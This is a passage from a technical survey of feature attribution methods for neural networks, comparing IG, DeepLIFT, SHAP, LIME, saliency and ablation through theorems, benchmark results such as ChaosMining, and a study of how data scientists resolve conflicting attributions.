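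They offer no exact general equivalence between DeepLIFT and IG. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each unit separately and then multiplies the averages, but a product of averages is generally not the average of the product. The result can therefore depend on how a network computes its function. These two networks give the same output for every input:

$$A=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

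$$B=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for network A and (2, −1) for network B. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence on wiring as a reason to reject DeepLIFT and ε-LRP. DeepLIFT can therefore agree with IG on one network and disagree with it on another that gives the same output for every input.

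In the tests by Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT was usually close to IG. The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply one signal by another. DeepLIFT's rewritten backward pass doesn't cover multiplication. For max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂) at (2, 1), the output is 1, and IG splits it into 0.75 and 0.25. DeepLIFT gives each feature 1, which adds up to 2, so it loses completeness. The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply signals.

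| Methods | Must give the same scores if |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT, IG, ablation | the model is linear and the baseline is zero |
| IG, Shapley values, ablation | the model is additive and the baseline is the same |
| ε-LRP, gradient × input | all nonlinear units are ReLUs |
| ε-LRP, DeepLIFT | there are no biases, units output zero for zero, and the baseline is zero |
| Gradient × input, IG | the network uses only ReLUs, has no biases, and the baseline is zero |

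A trained network can nearly meet a condition for agreement even when its design doesn't guarantee it. Ancona and colleagues trained two networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and both reached 87.3 per cent accuracy. All the methods gave practically the same scores on the simpler one, a shallow network without recurrence, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently of the others. The scores differed on the other network, an LSTM. Methods can therefore agree much more on one model than on another that is equally accurate on the same reviews.

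### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put gradient methods and perturbation methods into one framework. An explanation, in their account, is a simple model *g* that imitates the complicated model *f* around the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of simple models, $\mathcal Z$ generates nearby inputs by combining $x_0$ with random noise $\xi$, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on those inputs. In all eight methods the simple model is linear, and its weights are the attribution. The methods differ in $\mathcal Z$ and $\ell$. The baseline is zero.

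| Method | Nearby inputs | What the linear model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small Gaussian noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| IG | points on the line from zero to the input | slopes |
| Gradient × input | points on that line very close to the input | slopes |
| LIME | input with random features set to zero, closer copies weighted more | outputs |
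| Kernel SHAP | input with random features set to zero, weighted by Shapley's rule | outputs |
| Ablation | input with one feature set to zero | change in output |

SmoothGrad's error is the average of $\|\nabla f(x_0+\xi)-w\|^2$ over the noise. The mean minimises an average squared distance, so the best *w* is the average gradient, which is how SmoothGrad is defined. For IG, the nearby inputs are $\xi x_0$, where $\xi$ runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to $\xi$ includes a factor of $x_0$, so the best weights are $x_0$ times the average gradient along the line. Shrinking the noise turns SmoothGrad into the gradient, and shrinking the line towards $x_0$ turns IG into gradient × input. The two methods in each pair can differ on a saturated function such as 1 − e^(−5x), which is much flatter near x = 1 than on average along the line from zero.

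A few methods fall outside this account. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP depend on how a network is built as well as the function it computes, so no approximation of the function alone can reproduce them. Saliency with absolute values can't recover a negative weight. Ablation fits the account less well than the remaining methods, because its linear model approximates the drop in output rather than the output itself.

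Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over the whole input space:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f,g,x)$$

If an explanation *g*\* has an error of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of the input, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least *d*. Here *d* is the smallest maximum error that any simple model can achieve over all points. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from the input to the point where *g*\* is least accurate. The error at that point is the largest that *g*\* makes anywhere, so it can't be smaller than *d*.

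For example, let *f* be x² for x between 0 and 1, let the input be 1, and measure error as the vertical gap between a straight line and the curve. The gradient gives the tangent 2x − 1, which is very accurate near x = 1 but off by 1 at x = 0. The IG score corresponds to the line y = x, which is exact at both ends but off by 0.25 in the middle. Even the line with the smallest maximum error, x − 1/8, is off by 0.125 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, so no straight line is accurate over the whole range.

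The theorem explains why scores can differ, but it doesn't imply that rankings must, since two linear models with different weights may still put the features in the same order. The second neighbourhood may also extend far from the input, into regions of no practical interest. If *f* is linear, *d* is zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect different scores.

In an experiment by Han and colleagues, the family of methods that did best depended on the test. They trained networks on a 20-column table of national life expectancy and a 24-column table of home-equity loans. For 100 test rows, they altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, ablation, IG and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient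 and SmoothGrad did best.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by a rule that if the model is itself linear, the explanation should recover it. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights. The other five fail because they return weight times value. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1), the rule therefore counts (3, 1) as right and (0.3, 1) as wrong, but someone who wants to know how the inputs produced the output of 1.3 needs (0.3, 1). The rule suits questions about sensitivity, but using it for questions about contribution assumes without argument that the weights are the right answer.

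A stronger objection is that methods that only switch features on and off can't detect how the output changes between those two settings. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so ablation at x = 1 gives a score of zero. But the slope there is −3.14, and the output rises to 1 and falls back to zero between the two points.

### What complete methods can't reveal about nearby inputs

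A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise their score, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Both questions are about how a model's output changes near the current input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether someone who sees only the attribution can answer such questions.

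Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, on an additive model, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would get alone. IG meets both conditions, as does SHAP in its usual form, which fills in absent features without regard to the values of the present ones.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the input, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the interval the user is asking about, as an all-zero baseline usually does. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

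A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the model behaves between 0.8 and 1.2. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls as 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both, even though a small increase in the feature would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

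Conversely, two functions can be identical near the input and have different scores. If f(x) = x still holds between 0.8 and 1.2 but the function bends elsewhere so that its output at zero is 5, the score becomes −4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with exactly that behaviour whose score is exactly that number. With several features, they build the model as a sum of separate functions, and linearity lets them set each score independently.

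Now suppose the user applies some rule to the score to decide between "rising" and "falling". Take the rule's chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and its chance of being right on the falling model where it does worst. Statisticians call these two rates specificity and sensitivity (a different sense of the word from the one used so far). The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

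A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, so no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing for every model in the set. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it.

This describes the worst case. Someone who knows more about the model may do better, and training may rarely produce the awkward functions used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a very small family of models, axⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and for suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of these models.

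They also tested trained networks on five tables and three image collections. For each test case, they varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and IG performed close to chance almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method performed close to chance.

The decision rule may explain part of the poor result for SHAP and IG. To predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, the experimenters checked whether its score exceeded a threshold. But the score also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below the baseline. The loan applicant's years scored −2 against the average applicant, although more years would raise the prediction. Dividing the score by the feature's value minus its baseline would fix this. The problem is consistent with the experimenters'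 finding that IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no value lies below the minimum. It doesn't affect the theorem, which allows any decision rule.

The theorem leaves several cases open:

- **Linear models.** These are not rich enough to meet the second assumption, and the common methods describe them correctly.
- **Very small changes.** The gradient is perfectly reliable for changes that are small enough, while complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on the distant baseline.
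- **Conditional SHAP.** This version fills in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it, but they have not proved one.
- **Asking the model directly.** A user who can run the model many times doesn't need the attribution to answer a local question.

For that last option they give a formula. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* times the change in a feature, the user cares about output changes of at least ε, and the feature can move by up to δ. Running the model at *n* random points never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

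$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features need roughly 20,000 runs.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues shows that an explanation must be inaccurate in some neighbourhood, perhaps a distant one. Bilodeau and colleagues show, more specifically, that the scores can be uninformative in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

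Neither result proves that methods must disagree. Sarpong and Commey summarise Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, "so disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable". Later in the survey they name the requirements as linearity, completeness and a faithfulness criterion, which is closer to the source if faithfulness means reliably revealing what the model does near the input. The conclusion about disagreement still doesn't follow. The models in the proof are additive, so IG and SHAP give identical scores on them when the baseline is the same, and both methods fail to show whether the output is rising or falling.

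*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does have the form that Sarpong and Commey describe. It contains a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others by a linear formula. The four-line proof starts from the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. The conflict is between feature rankings from different models, so it would arise even if everyone used the same attribution method.

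## How often do methods agree on tables, text and images?

Few trained networks meet the conditions for exact agreement, so experiments are needed to show how closely the methods agree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues, who interviewed the 25 data scientists and defined the six measures, compared the methods on tables, text and images in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). For the later peer-reviewed version, they re-ran the experiments on tables, which changed some of the numbers.

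They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, IG, LIME and Kernel SHAP in pairs. For each of the 15 pairs, they measured how well the two methods' attributions of the same prediction matched, then averaged over the test cases.

Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS holds seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial tool used by judges had rated each defendant a high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit holds 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants, and the models classified them by risk of default. The text came from AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles on four topics. For images, Krishna and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They explained its predictions on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which come with outlines of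 the objects in them.

The comparisons differ in more than the kind of data:

| | Tables | Text | Image regions | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 7 or 20 columns | about 44 words | outlined regions | 50,176 pixels |
| Model | logistic regression, two tree models, neural network | LSTM | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Methods | all six (only LIME and Kernel SHAP for trees) | all six | LIME and Kernel SHAP | the four gradient methods |
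| Test cases | 1,198 and 200 | 7,600 | 1,449 | 1,449 |

Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples or steps in each method until the attributions stopped changing much, so sampling noise should explain only a small part of the disagreement.

### Two groups of methods on tables

On both tables, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. These patterns held across models, measures and values of *k*, and they match the split between slopes and contributions that the algebra predicts. A seventh method, L2X, which trains a second network to pick out informative features, agreed poorly with all the others on COMPAS.

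The same two groups appeared in a study with far more features. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), neural networks predicted cognitive test scores from measurements of brain scans. IG and gradient × input correlated at 0.96 or higher. The gradient's correlation with either was near zero or negative (−0.35 in one case).

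The low figures partly reflect the choice of measure. The researchers kept the signs of the scores and standardised the measurements so that zero meant average. About half of the values are then negative, and for those a contribution has the opposite sign to the slope. Signed scores from the two groups can therefore be almost uncorrelated even in a linear model, although rankings by absolute size would still partly match.

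Krishna and colleagues also counted the pairs of methods whose rankings of the COMPAS columns were negatively correlated for more than one defendant. For the neural network, this was true of 10 of the 15 pairs in the 2022 version and 14 in the re-run.

Neither count measures how often methods disagree, because a few defendants are enough for a pair of methods to be counted. Suppose two methods' correlations averaged 0.5 over the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If they followed a bell curve, the correlation would still be negative for about 57 of the 1,198 defendants, or 5 per cent.

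On COMPAS, with *k* set to 5, the averages were higher for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other four measures. Random rankings would produce the same pattern, because those two measures have the highest chance levels. This pattern is therefore not evidence that methods find the right columns but put them in the wrong order.

Rank agreement is more informative because its chance level is the same for every *k*. It fell as *k* grew, so the methods must have matched better at the top of their rankings than further down. Someone who needs only the most important column therefore faces less disagreement than someone who reads the whole list.

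### Does a wider table bring more disagreement?

Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit's 20 columns allow more possible rankings than COMPAS's seven, which makes a match less likely. This is certainly true of rank agreement, where the level expected by chance drops from 0.14 to 0.05. The lower scores could therefore come from the larger number of possible rankings, even if the methods are no worse at finding the same columns.

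The models also learned less from German Credit than from COMPAS. In the 2022 version, the neural network classified 84 per cent of the COMPAS test cases correctly, but only 70 per cent of the German Credit ones. Since 700 of the 1,000 German applicants are good risks, a model that called everyone a good risk would do about as well. Attribution methods may disagree on the German Credit network because it learned no strong pattern for them to describe.

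For the later version, Krishna and colleagues added a table on forest cover with 54 columns and one on gas concentrations with 128. They used rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of columns. Disagreement did not change drastically from seven columns to 128, except that LIME and Kernel SHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the widest table. Both rely on sampling at that width, so estimation error may have contributed.

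These four tables give little support to the idea that more features generally mean more disagreement, though the tables also differ in other ways. Training models on the same table with different numbers of columns would be a better test.

### Text

The LSTM assigned 91 per cent of the test sentences to the right topic. Krishna and colleagues set *k* to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They take this to mean that the methods disagree on over 90 per cent of the top features, but two methods could choose the same 11 words in different orders and still score zero.

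In an appendix, they try a measure that gives partial credit when a feature's two ranks are close. Each shared feature scores 1 − *d*/*k*, where *d* is the difference between its two ranks, and they divide the total by *k*. For the lender's pair of attributions, with *k* = 3, the result is 0.56, compared with 0.33 for rank agreement. They apply the measure only to COMPAS, where it also gives higher values than rank agreement.

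On text, the methods agreed moderately by the other measures. Gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings of 44 words. Rank correlations were high among the gradient methods, although IG matched the other three less well. Rank correlations with other methods were 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP.

The two groups are less distinct on text than on tables, where the gradient and gradient × input disagreed strongly. This is probably because of how text enters the network. In a table, one column may hold a 0 and the next a 30, so multiplying each column's gradient by its value easily changes how the columns rank. The LSTM receives each word as a list of 300 numbers. If these lists are of similar overall size, multiplying by them changes the ranking of the words much less.

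Recent work on text has moved from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer with about 400 million weights that sorted summaries of medical papers into five categories without training on that task. The paper compares the top 20 tokens from SHAP, LIME, ablation, gradient × input and a method that multiplies the network's attention weights by their gradients.

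The methods agreed strongly on the four specific categories, such as cancers and heart disease, and much less on the fifth, a catch-all for general conditions. The model correctly classified 75 to 86 per cent of the papers in the specific categories but only 6 per cent of those in the general one. The network, methods and feature unit were the same for all five categories, so agreement can vary widely within a single modality. The result is also consistent with weak learning having contributed to the disagreement on German Credit.

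The ablation scores explain a probability, while the gradient × input scores explain the raw score from which the network computes that probability. This flaw in the comparison may account for some of the disagreement measured in every category.

### Images

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed more closely on image regions than on tables or text. Their rank correlation was 0.90, their feature agreement was 0.95, and their signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, was 0.82.

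This result is less impressive than it seems. The regions were PASCAL's outlines of whole objects, so a photograph of one dog on a lawn may have little more than two regions to rank, the dog and the background. Random rankings of two regions agree half the time. The methods are also similar, differing mainly in how much weight they give to each altered copy.

The same pair agreed much less on another set of images. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) describes a small pilot study of a network that finds malaria parasites in blood smear images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.48, Grad-CAM and SHAP 0.51, and Grad-CAM and LIME 0.57. A correlation of 0.90 is evidently not typical of image data, even for closely related methods.

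For the gradient methods, Krishna and colleagues ranked every pixel and found almost no agreement. IG and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and the correlations for the other pairs were not much higher. Even gradient × input and IG, which agreed strongly on tables, agreed little on images.

The rank correlation of 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad is too low to be explained only by disagreement over the order of unimportant background pixels, which the measure also counts. If an object covers a fifth of the picture and two methods both rank all of its pixels above the background, their correlation is 0.48 even when the order is otherwise random. The much lower value implies that IG and SmoothGrad usually failed to share even this rough division.

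Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement could depend heavily on how finely the image is divided. Their experiment can't confirm this because it also changed the methods. A simple test, missing from the paper, would add up the pixel scores within each outlined region and compare all six methods on the same regions.

### Does disagreement depend on the modality?

Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on tables, and both very high and very low agreement on images. How the modalities rank depends on which methods are compared. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed more on images than on tables or text, while gradient × input and IG agreed strongly on tables and hardly at all on images.

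The model also changed along with the data, which can change the attributions even if the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout to compare models whose predictions agreed. Mean agreement between the attributions was 0.68 for two tree models but 0.42 for a tree model and a linear one. These scores compare models rather than methods, but they show how much attributions can change when an experiment replaces a small network on a table with an LSTM on text.

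The design supports comparisons between pairs of methods on the same model and data. These comparisons revealed the two groups on tables and showed higher correlations for LIME than for Kernel SHAP on text. The design can't isolate the effect of modality, because no comparison between modalities holds the model, the number of features and the feature unit fixed.

Sarpong and Commey summarize the study by Krishna and colleagues as a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Krishna and colleagues report no such median, but they use 0.5 as a cut-off for calling a disagreement non-trivial, which may be where the number came from. A pooled median would mean little anyway, since the correlations of 0.90 and 0.001 both come from the same network and photographs, and the result would depend on how many pairs of each kind were included.

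### Does disagreement grow with model complexity?

On both tabular datasets, the methods disagreed about as much for the neural network as for logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so methods are more likely to go wrong in different ways. This comparison between models is much better than the one between modalities because the data, features and methods were all the same.

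Part of the result nevertheless follows from algebra. Logistic regression adds up weight times value for each column and passes the total through a sigmoid. The slope for column *i* is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=s(x)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the column's weight and $s(x)$ is a positive factor that is the same for every column. The gradient and SmoothGrad must therefore both rank the columns by $|w_i|$. With a zero baseline, gradient × input and IG must both rank them by $|w_i x_i|$. Each of these pairs has a rank correlation of exactly 1, so the neural network could only match it or do worse.

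Pairs of methods from different groups disagreed even on logistic regression, the simplest model in the study. The weights and the weighted values both describe that model correctly, so the disagreement isn't caused by poor approximation. Greater model complexity may add to the disagreement.

The tree models have no useful gradients, so only LIME and Kernel SHAP can be compared on them. These two methods showed similar disagreement on the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees.

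Ancona and colleagues' two film-review networks are stronger evidence that the model matters. They were equally accurate, but the methods agreed closely on only one of them, probably because words contributed almost independently in that network. How strongly features interact may therefore matter more than complexity in general, since a large model can be close to additive while a model that just multiplies two inputs is not.

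### How people choose between conflicting attributions

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people what they would do when two attributions conflict. Thirteen were academics and 12 worked in industry, and 20 had used attribution methods in their own work. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, and each pair showed two methods' scores for the neural network's prediction about one COMPAS defendant. Participants were told to assume that the prediction of high risk was correct.

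In 68 per cent of the responses, participants said that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who saw the gradient beside SmoothGrad found at least some agreement, while everyone who saw it beside IG found at least some disagreement. People looking at bar charts therefore noticed the same two groups that appear in the measures.

The 68 per cent depends on which defendants the participants saw, so it doesn't estimate how often methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose those defendants. In the main text, they say they picked examples with various levels of agreement. In an appendix, they say they picked the defendant for whom each pair's rank correlation was highest, which would mean that participants saw each pair of methods where their rankings agreed most.

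Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which attribution to rely on, or answered "it depends". Most pairs produced no consensus, though few people trusted gradient × input, which they chose only 7 per cent of the time. Krishna and colleagues found three common reasons for preferring one method:

- **Its theory or publication date (33 per cent).** Some participants cited IG's axioms, and some simply assumed that newer methods were better.
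- **A match with intuition (32 per cent).** Participants expected certain columns to matter, such as the number of prior crimes, and trusted the attribution that ranked them highly.
- **The kind of data (23 per cent).** Participants said that they used LIME or SHAP for tables, often without giving any further reason.

Relying on intuition is risky when an attribution is meant to show whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave importance only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who preferred the more familiar-looking attribution might never have investigated. The experiment on tables doesn't support the third reason, because it compared LIME and Kernel SHAP with other methods and not with a correct answer.

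A few answers did concern what the methods measure. One participant saw no reason to believe that the gradient holds "anywhere other than very locally". That is a good reason to reject the gradient when asking how much a feature contributed to the output, but not when asking how sensitive the output is to that feature.

Nineteen of the 25 participants also described their daily work, and 14 of them said they encountered disagreements in it. Of these 14, seven had a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how faithfully each attribution described the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of participants either used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve a disagreement, which means 12 of these 14 people.

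## Does a method that works on one kind of data work on another?

No ranking of attribution methods has held up across every kind of data. In the broadest test, the ChaosMining benchmark, Shi and colleagues hide a small relevant signal in a lot of irrelevant data, using tables, images and sound, so the right answer is known. They train networks from scratch on each kind of data and check whether saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients (IG) and feature ablation find the signal. Saliency, which is the simplest of the four and needs the least computation, led on two of the three kinds of data. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is the best method, but part of its lead comes from how they scored the methods and laid out the data.

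| | Formulas | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant signal | 1 to 10 columns | a 32-by-32-pixel picture | one channel with a spoken word |
| Irrelevant data | 100 columns | the rest of a 224-by-224 image | nine channels |
| Networks | small fully connected networks | convolutional networks and vision transformers | recurrent and convolutional networks, a transformer |
| Score | functional precision | intersection over union (IoU) | apparently the share of attribution mass |
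| Chance level | 0.01 to 0.09 | about 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Best method | saliency | ablation or saliency | saliency |

The networks, the feature unit and the score all change between modalities, so a score of 0.5 on images doesn't mean the same as 0.5 on audio. Only the ranking of the methods can be compared across them. Shi and colleagues used an all-zero baseline throughout and repeated each experiment five times.

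### Formulas with 100 noise columns

The 15 formulas range from y = a and y = a² to a ten-column mixture of sines, logarithms and fractions. Shi and colleagues drew every column, relevant or not, from the same bell curve centered on zero, with a variance of 0.33, and cut values off at −1 and 1. Each table had 10,000 rows, a fifth of them for testing. The standard network was three layers deep and 100 units wide. They then varied one setting at a time, such as the number of noise columns, the amount of training data or the learning rate.

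Saliency consistently had the highest functional precision. All four methods found more of the relevant columns when the network predicted better. Results improved with deeper networks and more data but worsened with wider networks, perhaps because the extra units memorised noise.

Functional precision also favours slopes over contributions on these tables. Suppose a network has learned y = *a* but gives each of the 100 noise columns a slope of 0.05. Saliency ranks *a* first in every row, because its slope is 1. Ablation and IG multiply the slope by the column's value. In almost every row, at least one noise column has a value of −1 or 1, so its absolute contribution is 0.05. These methods therefore rank *a* too low when it lies between −0.05 and 0.05, which happens in about 7 per cent of rows. For y = *a*², they rank *a* too low in about 30 per cent of rows, because *a*² is below 0.05 whenever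 *a* is between about −0.22 and 0.22. Saliency ranks *a* too low in only 3 or 4 per cent.

In those rows, *a* contributed less to the output than a noise column did. Ablation and IG describe this correctly, but their functional precision still falls.

One of the formulas is an extreme case:

$$y=a+\tfrac12b^2+\tfrac13c^3+\tfrac14d^4+\tfrac15e^5+\tfrac16f^6+\tfrac17g^7+\tfrac18h^8$$

The answer key lists all eight columns, but *h* contributes less than 0.01 in about 80 per cent of rows, and 0.01 is also the level of random noise that Shi and colleagues added to the target. A network therefore gains little accuracy from learning *h*, so it is hardly an error for an attribution method to leave it out.

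An appendix to the same study asks how close each method comes to its own exact value, meaning the score it would give if applied to the formula instead of the network. For saliency this is the formula's slope, and for ablation it is the change in the formula when one column becomes zero. For IG, Shi and colleagues move from the baseline to the input in equal steps and add up the changes due to one column:

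$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[f(x^{(s)})-f\big(x^{(s)}\text{ with }x_i\text{ moved back one step}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x^{(s)}$ is the point reached after *s* of the *S* steps. With one step, this sum equals the ablation score, and with many steps it approaches the IG score. For x₁x₂ at (2, 1), each feature scores 2 with one step and 1.1 with ten, and the exact IG score is 1.

On this measure the order reversed. IG came closest to its exact values, ablation was next, and saliency was worst. (The comparison leaves out DeepLIFT, whose scores depend on a network's wiring.)

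Saliency can be best at finding the columns a formula uses and worst at estimating its own values, because a network can match the formula's outputs closely without matching its slopes. Suppose the network has learned a + 0.005 sin(100a) in place of y = a. Its output and its IG score are each off by at most 0.005, but its slope varies between 0.5 and 1.5. A slope of 0.5 is a poor estimate of the true slope of 1, but it is ten times a noise column's slope of 0.05, so saliency still ranks *a* first.

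Shi and colleagues also credit saliency with using little memory and time and with being consistent from row to row. IG did use much more memory and time than the other methods. Consistency is weaker evidence for saliency, because saliency measures the slope, and the slope of y = a is the same in every row even though a correct contribution has to change with the value of *a*.

Shi and colleagues also used the methods for feature selection on a bank's customer satisfaction table with 369 columns. The procedure trains a network, scores the columns on validation data, removes the lower-scored half and repeats until three columns remain. With Ablation, IG or DeepLIFT, it consistently gave better predictions than with linear models, decision trees or support vector machines. Shi and colleagues do not credit Saliency, which did best on the formulas, with this result.

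This may be because slopes don't measure how much a column varies. If a column is zero for nearly every customer, the network's output may change steeply with it, but removing it would change few predictions. So even within tables, the best method for finding the terms of a formula may not be the best for choosing which columns to keep.

### A small picture on a large background

For the image test, Shi and colleagues pasted small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as ships and frogs, onto larger backgrounds. The task was to identify the object. The background was either random noise or a photograph of flowers, and the picture was either always in the centre or in a random place, which makes four conditions. They trained eight networks on 50,000 images per condition and tested them on another 10,000.

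Two of the networks, AlexNet and VGG-13, never did better than guessing. On these, only saliency spread its scores evenly over the image, as one would hope when a network has learned nothing. The other methods produced uneven heatmaps, so some of the structure in their heatmaps must come from the method or the pixel values.

In Shi and colleagues' image tests, ablation often scored best when the picture was in the centre, while saliency scored best on the convolutional networks when the position varied. These results are more mixed than their summary, in which they write that saliency "almost always" did best.

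The ablation setup explains much of this. To save time, the researchers divided the image into a seven-by-seven grid and replaced one cell at a time with zeros. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, the same as the pasted picture. A centred picture covers pixels 97 to 128 in both directions, exactly filling the middle cell. Ablation therefore had one feature containing the whole picture and nothing else, an advantage it would not have with real photographs.

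The IoU score adds to Ablation's advantage, because one stray pixel can stretch the rectangle used for scoring across the image. Ablation gives all 1,024 pixels of a cell the same score, so its top pixels form a compact block. Saliency, IG and DeepLIFT score every pixel separately, so their top pixels can be more scattered. Shi and colleagues blurred the heatmaps before scoring, though, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 6 pixels, which should remove many isolated pixels.

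DenseNet, one of the convolutional networks, shows how much the grid matters. Its ablation score was 0.857 with centred pictures and 0.400 with random positions. With centred pictures, perfect ablation would give only the middle cell a high score. The blur would round off that cell's corners and the rectangle would grow to about 34 by 34 pixels, giving an IoU of about 0.89, close to DenseNet's 0.857.

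When the picture is placed at random, it usually overlaps four cells. Even if ablation always chose the cell with the largest overlap, its average IoU would be about 0.41 before blurring. Blurring changes this figure somewhat, but the score would still fall by roughly half. The drop to 0.400 is therefore not evidence that ablation, or DenseNet, became worse at finding the picture.

Vision transformers have a similar problem because they first cut an image into patches. Shi and colleagues found that a model with 32-pixel patches did better than one with 16-pixel patches when the picture inside the image was centred, and worse when it moved. They suggest that smaller patches mix in less background. The geometry supports this. A centred picture fills exactly one large patch or four small ones. In a random position, it usually touches four large patches, filling 25 per cent of their combined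 area, or nine small ones, filling 44 per cent.

Other networks also did better with centred pictures, even convolutional ones, which in theory should recognise an object equally well anywhere. All the methods scored higher on flower backgrounds than on random noise, though saliency improved only a little and the other three improved a lot. Shi and colleagues suggest that ablation does well against flowers because it removes whole patches, and a patch of a photograph is coherent, unlike a patch of noise. The grid can't explain the difference, since it was the same on both backgrounds. The networks also performed better on flowers, so there was more for every method to pick up.

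IG had its own disadvantage because Shi and colleagues ran it with only ten steps. Ten steps would be nearly enough for the loan model, where income would get 28.8 points instead of 30. The slopes of an image network fluctuate far more, so ten steps may well be too few there. A completeness check would show how much of IG's low ranking comes from this setting.

### One spoken word among ten channels

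Each recording in the audio test lasts one second and has ten channels. One channel contains speech, and the network has to identify which of 35 words, such as "left" or "seven", is spoken. The other nine channels contain either random noise or animal sounds from a rainforest. Shi and colleagues used about 85,000 recordings to train each network and 10,000 to test it.

Saliency came first and IG last in all eight combinations of network and background. These results are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because they share the same spoken words, channel layout and scoring rule.

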